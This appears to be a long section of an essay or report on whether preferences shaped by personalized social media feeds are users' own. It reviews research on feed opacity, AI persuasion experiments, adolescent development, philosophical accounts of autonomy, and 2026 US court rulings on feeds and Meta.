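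Publication helps with only part of the explanation. Under X's August 2026 weights, an engineer could report that nearly all of the parking post's score for likes and replies came from a predicted 30% chance of a reply, but she usually couldn't say why the prediction was 30%. The network turns the woman's history into long lists of numbers and combines them using a huge number of settings that training adjusted together. No single setting has to represent "gets annoyed about parking". The engineer could delete one old reply from the history and see whether the prediction fell. But if the woman has argued about fifty similar posts, deleting any one of those replies may change nothing, even though together they explain the prediction.

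Not knowing how a feed selects posts matters most when a user treats the feed as a sample of the world. Suppose Daniel sees twenty reports of crimes by immigrants. If they were drawn at random from all local crime reports, they would be some evidence about who commits crimes in his town. If the feed chose them because he tends to reply to such posts, they are almost no evidence of how common these crimes are. Daniel can check whether each report is true and judge any argument it contains, but he can't tell how much weight the twenty reports deserve unless he knows how they were selected.

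Complexity alone doesn't make a feed's ranking hard to predict. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,250 people could predict 25 ways of ranking a feed. Participants saw political posts in ranked order, with no explanation, and then guessed which of two new posts the same algorithm would place higher. They did well when the algorithm followed a familiar concept that formed a single idea and applied it much as they would. If any of these conditions failed, their guesses were close to random. A language model that ranks posts by whether they are about politics can therefore be predictable despite its billions of settings, while a simple count of certain words may not be. For most people, a formula that adds up likes, replies and viewing time probably isn't a single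 idea.

### The newspaper editor

A newspaper editor's judgment is also mostly hidden from readers. They don't learn which stories she dropped, and she may be unable to explain why she put one on the front page, or may give reasons she thought of only afterward. If opaque selection makes readers' opinions less their own, this applies to newspapers too.

Still, a newspaper reader knows more about how her news was selected than Daniel does. She knows that front-page stories are roughly those somebody thought important or likely to sell papers, and she probably chose the paper knowing its politics. Every other reader gets the same front page, so rival papers can point out what it left out and embarrass the editor. Nobody else sees Daniel's feed. Researchers can test feeds with automated accounts, but such tests show general patterns, not what was left out of Daniel's own feed.

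Much of this difference comes from personalization. If a newspaper printed a separate edition for each subscriber and never let anyone compare them, its readers would be in almost the same position as Daniel, even with human editors. Opacity affects his autonomy by making an influence harder for him to judge. It also weakens public scrutiny of the company, which would matter even if Daniel judged every post perfectly.

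### Finding out that the feed is filtered

A user can know that an algorithm ranks her feed without knowing what it optimizes. Even if she knows both, she may not know how it has changed her.

In 2015, many people lacked even the most basic of these kinds of knowledge. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had shared a public post, and to say whether it would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed. When they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or hadn't visited often enough.

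The researchers then showed participants the posts Facebook had selected for them next to everything their friends had posted. Seven people discovered that friends they had thought inactive had been posting all along. One woman had assumed her feed was complete, so when she saw no posts from an acquaintance, she wrongly concluded that the two of them weren't close.

Many participants were angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filtering once they saw what it hid. When they could rearrange a sample of posts, they moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden", but they moved 43% of their friends between the categories for how often each friend should appear. Of the 30 people who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 21 had started trying to steer the feed, for example by changing settings or being more careful about what they liked. Twenty-four were at least as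 satisfied with it as before. The woman who had misjudged her acquaintance had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

These results are fairly reassuring by Christman's test, since most participants learned something unwelcome about their feed and did not reject it. But they learned which posts Facebook hid without being told how the filtering might have changed their tastes or opinions. The study was also small, had no control group and relied on participants' accounts of their later behavior.

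### What users know now

By 2018, awareness of feed algorithms had spread, but understanding was uneven. Fortune (2018) reported a Pew survey in which 53% of adult American Facebook users said they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feeds and others did not. In the nationally representative survey for Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), 40% said they did not understand algorithms, 36% felt in control of what they saw and 69% wanted to know more about how the algorithm decides. The surveys' questions differ too much to show a trend.

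Many users now have a rough idea of what feeds optimize. Young adults surveyed by Kim and colleagues believed that feeds rely mainly on engagement. The trade publication Decision Marketing reports that 88% of daily social media users think about how their actions affect what they see. But they may not know which actions count. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations.

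People who understand algorithms don't always act on that knowledge. *When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who knew more about algorithms worried more about misinformation but were less inclined to correct it. Chung suggests that they may feel powerless, although the survey did not measure this. Her main analysis also linked knowledge to less interest in seeking out opposing views, but that link was not significant in simpler analyses. These results don't show whether the knowledge or the passivity came first. If Chung is right about the cause, many knowledgeable users are resigned to their feeds' influence rather than content with it.

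It is much harder for users to know how a feed has changed them, because they would have to compare themselves with who they would have been without it. One of Kim and colleagues' participants remarked that users "are no longer themselves; they're literally their news feed". This remark expresses a suspicion but gives no way to identify which beliefs came from the feed. In the experiment that reranked hostile posts on X, most participants noticed no effect on their experience, though on average their feelings towards the other party had shifted.

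Better explanations might narrow the gap. *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025) notes that Instagram and LinkedIn have begun telling users why they see certain posts. *The Ranking Effect* reports that early explanations on Facebook did little, partly because they were too generic. None of these studies randomly assigned half of the users to learn how their feeds worked and then compared their opinions, tastes or viewing with those of the other half. Such an experiment would show whether awareness protects users.

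### Is hidden influence stronger?

People who worry about limited awareness often assume that influence is more effective when people don't notice it. Susser argues that invisible influence leaves people "radically susceptible to manipulation". The best tests of this idea use chatbots.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about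 the policy.

The experiment shows that this covert campaign was weak, but it doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy while the open one could argue from start to finish. To test whether secrecy itself helps, researchers need to keep the arguments the same and vary only what people know about them.

Several studies come close to doing so. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 9 points even when researchers warned people that it would try to persuade them. The warning made no detectable difference, though the data don't rule out a modest one. Removing facts and reasoned counterarguments from the AI's replies mattered far more. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment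 on more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most people believed the labels. Awareness can even increase an influence. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who believed they were talking to a human.

Other evidence suggests that making people aware of influence can help them resist it. *Whale You Go Green?* cites research in which people seldom detected manipulative turns in a conversation, but complied less after a well-timed warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports a protective effect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws a distinction that may reconcile these findings with the contrary evidence.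 Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation relies on deception. A warning may help people spot deception, but it gives them no cause to reject a good reason.

### Why a feed is not a chatbot

The 21-point figure probably overstates what a feed could do to political opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, attribute AI's advantage over human persuaders largely to how much information it can supply quickly in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than static messages written by the same models. A feed shows Daniel posts one after another and can't answer his objections.

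The 1-point figure could be too low for a feed. Velez and colleagues stress that chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. A feed can put openly persuasive posts in front of people who never asked for them, several times a day and for years. It can also lead them to follow new accounts, and it shows them real people, whose apparent numbers may make a view seem common. Seven weeks of X's ranked feed shifted political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of the covert chatbot, although the two experiments measured different opinions. The chatbot studies offer little guidance either way on tastes and habits, because a feed can keep Ines watching without winning an argument with her.

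A feed's influence is also partly open and partly hidden. Daniel can see that a post is meant to convince him, but he can't see why the feed showed him that post instead of a reply to it. No experiment on chatbots has tested this combination of open persuasion and hidden selection.

The strength of an influence also does not settle how much it threatens autonomy. An hour of open argument may change someone's mind a great deal, but for reasons she has examined and could defend. If a hidden selection of posts shifts her view by one point, she has had no such chance to examine the selection, though her view has hardly changed. Hidden influence would most damage her autonomy if it were also strong, and the evidence so far gives more reason to fear this for late-night viewing than for votes.

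## Are adolescents' feed-formed preferences less their own?

Ines is an adult, and she still can't put her phone down at midnight. A 14-year-old may find it even harder, because the ability to resist impulses develops later than the ability to reason.

### Reasoning matures before self-control

In *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. They separated cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, from psychosocial maturity, the ability to hold back when something is emotional, exciting or risky. On average, cognitive capacity reached adult levels at about 16, but psychosocial maturity not until after 18. A feed full of classmates is a social setting, and the review *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in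 the Latin American Context* reports that self-control is especially slow to mature around peers and in social settings.

A 16-year-old may therefore judge an argument about immigration about as well as Daniel does, but be worse than Ines at going to bed. Icenogle and colleagues favor a lower legal age limit for matters that depend mostly on reasoning and a higher one for those that depend heavily on self-control. By the same logic, a feed's effects on older teenagers' habits deserve more suspicion than its effects on their opinions, though this is an inference because the researchers did not study feeds.

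Adolescents and adults also overlap a lot. *On Becoming an Adult* (Franklin-Hall, 2013) quotes the psychologist David Moshman, who reviewed the research and concluded that people over 12 vary enormously in their thinking and that age explains surprisingly little of the variation. Even if the average 25-year-old has more self-control than the average 15-year-old, many 15-year-olds may have more than many adults.

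### How strongly teenagers react to likes

da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, studied how likes affect posting. Their model assumes that someone who gets more likes than expected will post again sooner, and someone who gets fewer will wait longer. A number called the learning rate measures how strongly each surprise changes the timing. The researchers fitted the model to the Instagram records of 7,718 people with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 with estimated ages of 30 to 39.

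The teenagers' average learning rate was 44% higher than the adults', but rates varied so much within each group that the gap was only 0.08 standard deviations. If the learning rates in both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen teenager would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time. The groups' audiences may also have differed. A teenager's followers may include most of the people whose opinions matter to her, which would make their likes more important to her.

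One experiment addressed this problem by giving everyone the same kind of audience. For 14 minutes, 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 people aged 30 to 40 posted memes and received likes from strangers. Partway through, likes dropped from about 30 per post to between 6 and 18. The younger group's mood fell by about 6 points on the study's scale and the older group's by about 3. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the drop in likes did not affect the two groups' posting speeds differently.

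Both studies are about social media in general, since an app with a chronological feed can also have a like button. Likes could still help form a preference. If a girl gets 200 likes for a photo of her makeup and 40 for a drawing, she may come to care more about makeup. Ranking affects those numbers because it determines who sees each post. But da Silva Pinho and colleagues measured when people posted and how they felt, not what they came to want. Claims about teenagers' brains need similar caution. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, notes that the most direct evidence on how the brain responds to likes comes from a single study, and that there is no direct evidence that recommenders deliver rewards on the kind of schedule slot machines use.

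### Ages at which use and life satisfaction are linked

Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, looked for ages at which social media might matter most. They followed 17,409 people in the UK aged 10 to 21, who reported their social media use and life satisfaction once a year for up to seven years. They compared each person's reports with that person's usual levels of use and satisfaction, so lasting differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament, should not produce a link between the two.

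Higher use than usual predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. The links were small. For a 12-year-old girl, moving up one step on a five-step scale of use, such as from less than an hour a day to between one and three hours, predicted a drop of 0.14 points on a seven-point satisfaction scale. At all ages, lower satisfaction also predicted slightly higher use a year later.

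The researchers tested 22 combinations of age and sex and found a significant link in seven. Chance alone would produce about one, so the pattern is probably not just noise. The exact ages at which the windows start and end are much less certain. For girls, the estimate was −0.08 at 13, inside the window, and −0.04 at 14, outside it, but the two confidence intervals largely overlap.

These links don't show that social media made anyone less satisfied. A girl who falls out with her friends at 12 might spend more time online that year and be unhappier the next, and the method can't rule out causes like this that change over time. Between 2011 and 2018, the survey asked how long people spent "chatting or interacting with friends" on social sites, and in the early years it named Bebo and MySpace as examples. It therefore provides little information about time spent watching videos that an algorithm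 picked. Life satisfaction is also different from autonomy, since a teenager who becomes worried about climate change may be less satisfied with life because of a concern that is entirely her own.

*Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* followed 1,632 people for a month and also found a small negative average association between social media use in general and later well-being. The association was stronger among people who were depressed or lonely, so a teenager's circumstances may matter as well as her age.

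### What ranking shows to young accounts

Recent studies of ranking have mostly examined what feeds show to young users. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) describes a test by Eltaher and colleagues of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, in which harmful content appeared sooner and more often on accounts registered to 13-year-olds than on accounts registered to older users. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) cites a finding by Figueira and colleagues that 83% of the videos on a child's recommendation feed were not made for children, although such videos can be harmless.

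The European Union bans platforms from using minors' profiles to target advertisements at them, but the legal definition of an advertisement doesn't cover commercial content from influencers or brands. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) found that TikTok's feed still matched such content to minors' profiles. A 14-year-old's loyalty to a brand of face cream could therefore begin with a video that she doesn't consider an ad and that doesn't legally count as one.

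A feed can also adapt quickly. According to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, TikTok often amplifies a user's interests within 200 recommendations. The median user watches about 90 videos a day, so this could take just over two days.

These studies show what young people may see, but not how it changes them. Researchers could learn more by assigning real teenagers to different feeds and tracking what they want over time, but this would raise ethical problems.

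### Is there an earlier self to consult?

Two hypothetical cases illustrate why theories of autonomy are hard to apply to adolescents. At 14, Tess stops eating meat after her feed shows her videos about factory farming. At 15, Owen sees young men in his feed who say they got rich by trading currencies, and he wants to leave school at 16 to do the same.

On historical accounts, autonomy often depends on whether a person would reject an influence if she knew about it, or would have resisted it at the time. Daniel had cared about schools and taxes for years before immigration replaced them as his concern, so we can at least ask what his earlier self would have thought. Tess at 13 liked burgers and had never considered where they came from. At 12 she wanted to be a vet, and at 11 a dancer. It isn't clear which of these earlier selves should have a veto, or why any of them should, since her family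 and earlier feeds had shaped them too.

Ruth had no earlier opinion about pottery either, but she could judge the new hobby against what she already knew about herself: how much she valued her Sundays, what she could afford and what usually bored her after a month. A 14-year-old has fewer settled priorities and tastes to judge a new interest against. If Tess learned today how the feed had picked her videos, she might not mind now but be furious next month.

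This shows that the historical test may have no stable answer for her, not that her vegetarianism fails it. It is also harder to say that the feed has displaced her real self, because that self is still forming. The worry about adolescents is better stated as one about who takes part in forming them.

### Schapiro: not yet herself

In *Childhood and Personhood*, the philosopher Schapiro asks why adults may overrule children for their own good but not each other. The usual answer is that children choose badly. Schapiro thinks this is inadequate, because adults are entitled to choose badly. For example, an injured man may refuse treatment that would save his life.

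Schapiro's own answer is that a child's choices, good or bad, are not yet fully the child's own. She imagines a friend who becomes severely depressed and sets out to quit a job she normally enjoys. The friend is no longer herself, so stopping her doesn't straightforwardly override her. Schapiro suggests that a child is not yet herself, because although her beliefs and desires cause what she does, she hasn't yet established a point of view from which to decide which of them represent her. Adults should listen to what a child wants as advice, but not treat it as final.

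A feed that ranks by engagement lets a child's impulses decide what she sees. If a four-year-old watches the same toy video ten times, the feed counts ten requests for more. Schapiro adds that adult authority is better than the rule of impulse only if adults protect the child's interests, help her learn to govern herself, and, as far as possible, give principled reasons for restricting her. A formula that ranks by predicted clicks and viewing time does none of these things.

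Her account fits young children better than teenagers. Her main examples are a two-year-old choosing pajamas and a six-year-old who draws on her father's desk. In an earlier article, she described adolescents as trying out identities "in a rather intense but provisional way". PLATO's *What Is a Child*, from an organization that promotes philosophy in schools, objects that many adults are also searching for themselves, and that children can often reflect clearly and speak in their own voices. Tess can explain what she objects to in factory farming and has kept to her decision through months of family dinners, so she seems to have made the choice her own.

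Schapiro could reply that she is justifying the general practice of giving adults authority over children, not judging individual choices. That is a fair reply, but it means we can't use her argument to determine whether Tess's preference is Tess's own.

### Feinberg: keeping the future open

In a 1980 essay, Joel Feinberg proposed that children have some adult rights that are held in trust until they are old enough to use them. Together these rights make up the "right to an open future". A two-month-old baby can't walk, for example, but anyone who cut off his legs would already be violating his future right to walk where he likes. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that the adults who act as trustees must protect these rights partly against the child himself. Owen's parents could therefore keep him in school, however sincerely he wants to leave, because leaving would close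 off many careers.

It is doubtful that the right also covers what a feed does to Owen's wishes. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, points out that an adult's autonomy rights don't forbid other people from shaping his preferences, so shaping a child's preferences can't violate those rights in advance. Whether the shaping is wrong depends on the method. Hypnotizing a man without his consent to cure his taste for whisky would be wrong, but telling him about the risk of cancer would not. On this view, making Owen want to be a trader does not itself close his future, but the feed would wrong him if it deceived him or damaged his ability to think for himself.

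Millum also doubts that the right gives much guidance. If it requires as many open options as possible, a mother violates it when she moves her son to an adequate school that teaches one fewer language. If it requires only a reasonable range, we need a separate argument for what counts as reasonable. Any feed takes hours that a teenager could have spent learning something else, so the right seems to help only where the loss is severe.

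At one point, Feinberg says a neutral state would ideally let the "largest and most random possible assortment of influences" work on a child. A feed that settles on a teenager's interests in a few days does almost the opposite, but a family with firm views may allow an even narrower range of influences. Millum thinks parents who refused to shape their children's values at all would be failing them.

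### Franklin-Hall: the beginning of a life

Franklin-Hall thinks it is a mistake to look for an ability that adults have and adolescents lack. Most older teenagers meet any standard of competence low enough for nearly all adults to meet. Yet few people conclude that parents should give up their authority once teenagers meet such a standard, because we want education to give teenagers much more than minimal competence.

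His solution depends on the difference between control over a particular choice and control over the course of one's life, which he calls life authorship. A man with a good career and family may lead an autonomous life even though advertisers routinely manipulate what he buys. Restricting a 16-year-old for a few years takes away some of her choices but not her authority over her life, as long as everyone knows she will soon have it in full. The restrictions also don't interrupt an adult life, because she hasn't started one. A parent may therefore be stricter with a 16-year-old than with a 22-year-old, even if the younger one is more mature.

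So a teenager's preference could be entirely her own and her parents could still be entitled to overrule it. But Franklin-Hall requires that the restriction be sincerely meant for her good and likely to achieve it, leave her an adequate range of options as an adult, and respect her conscience. Tess's parents may insist that she eat enough protein, but forcing her to eat meat would violate a moral conviction. Owen's parents may make him finish school. A platform can't claim the same authority merely because a user is 14. It might be able to claim it when switching off her feed at bedtime for her benefit, but not when ignoring her wishes to raise its revenue.

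Franklin-Hall also thinks teenagers can try out identities without making decisions that bind them for long, a freedom adults seldom have. A feed can help by making it easy to sample other lives. But to have that freedom, teenagers must be able to drop an interest as easily as they picked it up. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* cites earlier research in which TikTok users complained that marking videos "Not Interested" didn't stop similar ones from appearing. A boy who spent one miserable week watching videos about getting thin may keep seeing them after he has moved on.

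### The case for taking teenagers at their word

Discounting what teenagers want has drawbacks. The philosopher Gheaus observes that even small children have desires and plans, and that legitimate adult authority makes these more likely to be frustrated. For some teenagers, adults would be frustrating the plans that matter most to them.

A gay 14-year-old whose family never mentions homosexuality may first meet people like himself in a feed, and find a name for something he had already noticed. If adults dismiss what he says because he is young and his feed suggested it, they leave him under the influence of his family's silence, which he didn't choose any more than he chose the algorithm. Millum discusses a similar case, from the philosopher Mianna Lotz, of a child with atheist parents who wants to go to church. He thinks the child's present wish may deserve respect for its own sake, not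 only for the sake of the adult she will become.

Finding a community doesn't prove that the new identity fits. Owen has found one too, and its members tell him that only fools finish school. In both cases we have to ask what the teenager understands and whether the feed helped him learn something about himself or just promoted something to him.

It is harder to answer Franklin-Hall's point that adults also act on passion, misjudge risks and lack firm commitments. Most participants in the 2020 experiment on digital addiction, all adults, chose to set limits on their own screen time. If poor self-control makes a 14-year-old's midnight viewing less her own, it also makes Ines's less her own. Two people with the same reasons, self-control and attitudes should get the same verdict on whether a preference is autonomous, whatever their ages.

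### Less autonomous, less weighty or more protected?

People who worry about teenagers and feeds may have any of three conclusions in mind, and each needs different support.

| Conclusion | What it depends on | Tess's vegetarianism | Owen's wish to leave school |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference is not autonomous | The teenager's own reasons, self-control and attitudes | Probably false | Partly true, if he relies on false claims about traders' earnings |
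| Others may give it less weight than an adult's | Stage of life, and what acting on it would cost later | True only within narrow limits, because it is a matter of conscience | True |
| Those who shape it owe special care | The risk to a developing person, and their power to reduce it | True | True |

Age alone can't establish that a preference lacks autonomy. The developmental evidence suggests that teenagers are more likely to act on impulses they would disown, but whether a teenager does so in a given case depends on the individual. It is easier to justify giving a teenager's wishes less weight, at least when parents or schools are deciding and the stakes are high.

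The duty of care has the strongest support because it doesn't require showing that a particular preference is defective. A good teacher is careful about what she encourages her pupils to love, even though their love of it will be their own. Teenagers are also still developing the judgment they will use on every later influence. After a bad year with his feed, Daniel can fall back on habits of checking that he learned earlier, whereas Owen may be learning from his feed what counts as checking. The evidence that ranking causes harm is thin, but a company needs less evidence to have a reason to lower a user's exposure when it knows she is 13 and can do so easily.

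### Formed at 14, endorsed at 25

Suppose Tess still doesn't eat meat at 25 and is glad of it. On a structural account, her vegetarianism is now plainly her own. Historical accounts should usually agree, because the videos are now only a small part of the preference's history, which also includes eleven years of meals, arguments and chances to stop. Christman's question can also now be put to a settled person. However, her approval at 25 can't change how well she reasoned at 14.

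Approval can also be misleading. Suppose feeds persuade 100 teenagers to give up meat and 40 are still vegetarian at 25. If researchers asked only those 40, nearly all would approve, because most who stopped approving would have gone back to eating meat.

Owen's case is more troubling. Suppose he did leave school at 16, and at 25 he says he has no regrets. If he had stayed and become an electrician, he might well have had no regrets about that either. If either path would lead him to approve of it, his approval doesn't show which one he would have chosen with a clear head. Tess's approval is better evidence because she could have changed her mind at any meal, while Owen could not go back to being 16.

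Later approval doesn't absolve the platform either. If the feed had kept Tess awake until two in the morning with slaughterhouse footage, she could be grateful for the conviction and still blame the company. Later regret doesn't prove that a preference wasn't one's own. A 25-year-old can cringe at the band she adored at 14 even though she really did like it then.

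## Does the law treat a feed as a mirror of its users or as an influence on them?

A platform may have no legal duty to change a 13-year-old's feed, even if it ought to take special care over it. In the United States, that depends partly on whether judges think a personalized feed influences its user or reflects what she already likes. In August 2026, two judges reached seemingly conflicting conclusions a day apart. A federal judge in California called such feeds a mirror, while a state judge in New Mexico found that Meta had built its platforms to maximize engagement in ways that harm teenagers.

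### What California's law restricts

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving an "addictive feed" to anyone they know to be a minor, unless a parent consents. Platforms must also let parents limit a child's time on such a feed, with a default of one hour a day. From January 2027, platforms must determine which users are minors.

The definition of an addictive feed covers almost any feed that selects or ranks users' posts using information about the viewer or her device. It doesn't mention addiction or engagement, so a feed personalized to make teenagers better informed could need parental consent too. But the law exempts posts that a minor has "expressly and unambiguously" requested, including posts by a creator she has asked to see. Without her parents' consent, a platform could show Tess videos from a vegetarian cook she follows, but it could not use her viewing history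 to recommend videos about factory farming. In effect, the law lets a platform act on some of a minor's stated preferences but requires her parents' consent before it uses her revealed ones.

### How the mirror argument works

The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' content moderation as a similar kind of expression. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

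The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took up that distinction in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). Judge Nelson described a spectrum from algorithms that carry out human editors' directions and express the platform's own message to algorithms that show users their "revealed preferences". The First Amendment probably doesn't protect the second kind. Because platforms' designs differ, a trade association could not argue the point for all of them, so Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases.

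Judge Edward Davila ruled against the companies in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Each company said that its feed conveyed a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Meta said that its services reflect users' "particular interests and preferences", which helped Davila reach the opposite conclusion. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

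Davila reasons that the companies leave part of their message unspecified. They decide to show each user whatever will interest her, but a predictive model uses her data to determine what that is. A user sees cat videos because the model predicts they will interest her, not because the platform's executives think cats are good. When a platform bans hate speech, however, people at the company have judged that hate speech is bad, and Davila accepts that such judgments are expressive.

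A company must show that a law restricts its expression before the government has to justify the restriction. The companies failed to show this, so Davila did not have to decide whether feeds are addictive or whether SB 976 is a sensible response.

The mirror argument is therefore about who is speaking, not where users' interests came from. If a feed gave a girl a new interest in dieting, the company would still, on Davila's reasoning, have expressed no view about dieting. So California can consistently defend the ruling while insisting that feeds change their users. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) quotes the state's October filing, which calls personalized feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children.

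Davila's mirror metaphor is misleading, though, as a description of how preferences arise. If the company changed its formula to give more weight to likes and less to replies, the woman who quarrels about parking would see a different picture of herself, even though her behavior was the same. Davila may still be right on the legal question. He considered the fact that employees choose what the system maximizes, and held that this choice doesn't turn the result into a message.

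### Can searching replace a feed?

The companies also argued that the law violates young users' right to receive information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument in a September brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. Mackey (2026) argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that SB 976 keeps young people from relying on tools that help them use the internet fully.

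Davila's answer was that minors can still search for anything on the platforms. This answer depends more than any other part of his reasoning on feeds being mirrors. Searching works for people who know what they want, but Ruth would never have searched for a potter's wheel, and a gay 14-year-old may not yet have words for what he has noticed about himself. If a feed only reflected existing interests, losing it would mostly be inconvenient. The more a feed helps people discover or form interests, the more they lose without it. Evidence that feeds influence teenagers could therefore support both California's case for restricting feeds and the critics' case that the restriction deprives teenagers of something important.

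The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could show that the provisions are unconstitutional. Later in August he refused to suspend enforcement while the companies appealed, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. Meta then asked the Ninth Circuit to step in, saying it would otherwise have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). California replied in that court with its October filing.

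### Is ranking an editorial choice?

Critics of the ruling can say that giving an audience what it wants is a familiar kind of editing. The First Amendment protects a tabloid editor who picks her front page by what sold last week, even if she has no opinion about its subject. Davila would reply that the editor still chooses the stories, whereas personalized feeds could contain anything. But it isn't obvious that her paper should lose its protection if she let a program choose the stories by predicted sales. The Supreme Court has not said which feeds are protected, and the Ninth Circuit may draw the line differently than Davila did.

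The companies' other objection is that moderation and personalization are too intertwined for a court to separate. But Davila's distinction is workable even when a platform combines the two in one score, as the illustrative ranking formula does with clickbait penalties and predicted likes. The company could delete the predictions about the individual viewer and keep the penalties, which would be the same for everyone. It would then need another way to order the remaining posts, such as by date.

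This distinction can still produce odd results. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not stop platforms from showing minors how many likes a post has, because a like count is speech with a particular content. If both rulings stand, a platform may show a 14-year-old that 200 people liked her photo, but it needs her parents' consent before using her own likes to choose her next video. Neither court considered which practice has more influence on what she wants.

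### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs in the lawsuits over harm take the opposite view, that a feed is part of a product that acts on its user. They have a legal reason to do so, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for what other people post. The suits therefore blame the companies' own design. The New Mexico Department of Justice told state legislators in a presentation that it deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher.

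In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in one young woman's case. A judge let the verdict stand in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The verdict implies that a company can be liable for harm even though the user kept choosing to open its app. This limits deference to revealed preferences, but only narrowly, because the jury did not have to decide whether her wish to keep watching was her own, and a verdict about a whole service doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

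A federal appeals court ruling on August 10 allowed thousands of suits against social media companies to continue. Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok had claimed immunity under Section 230, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the Ninth Circuit said it had no jurisdiction over Meta's appeal at that stage, because Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not give immunity from being sued. The court did not decide whether feeds addict people or whether courts should defer to what users choose.

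### New Mexico's order

New Mexico's case against Meta examined how feeds work in the most detail. In the first phase, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed a $375 million penalty. In the second, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided whether Meta had created a public nuisance, the legal term for a harm to the whole community.

His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) draw on Meta's own research. A 2022 presentation reported that over one week, 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviors associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used it when they would probably otherwise have been asleep. A 2023 presentation described ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". Biedscheid also found that the platforms have benefits, such as helping members of marginalized groups find each other, and that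 other companies share responsibility.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could train its algorithms for other goals by asking users more often what they truly value, relying less on impulsive reactions, and measuring value over longer periods. These changes might provide the less risky ranking that Graff's comparison with negligence requires, but describing them doesn't show that they would work.

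IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that Biedscheid repeatedly compared Meta's platforms to a polluting factory, an analogy Meta had introduced to limit what the court could order. The comparison suits harms that spread beyond the user, such as disrupted classrooms. It fits harm to the user herself less well, because she opens the apps several times a day for enjoyment, while a factory's neighbors don't seek out its smoke.

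Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026), and required new child-safety measures. But he did not order Meta to change its ranking algorithm, repeatedly citing Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not (KANW, 2026). He also wrote in the order that infinite scroll and autoplay are common across the industry, so forcing only Meta to change them could damage it competitively (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He left such features to legislators and regulators.

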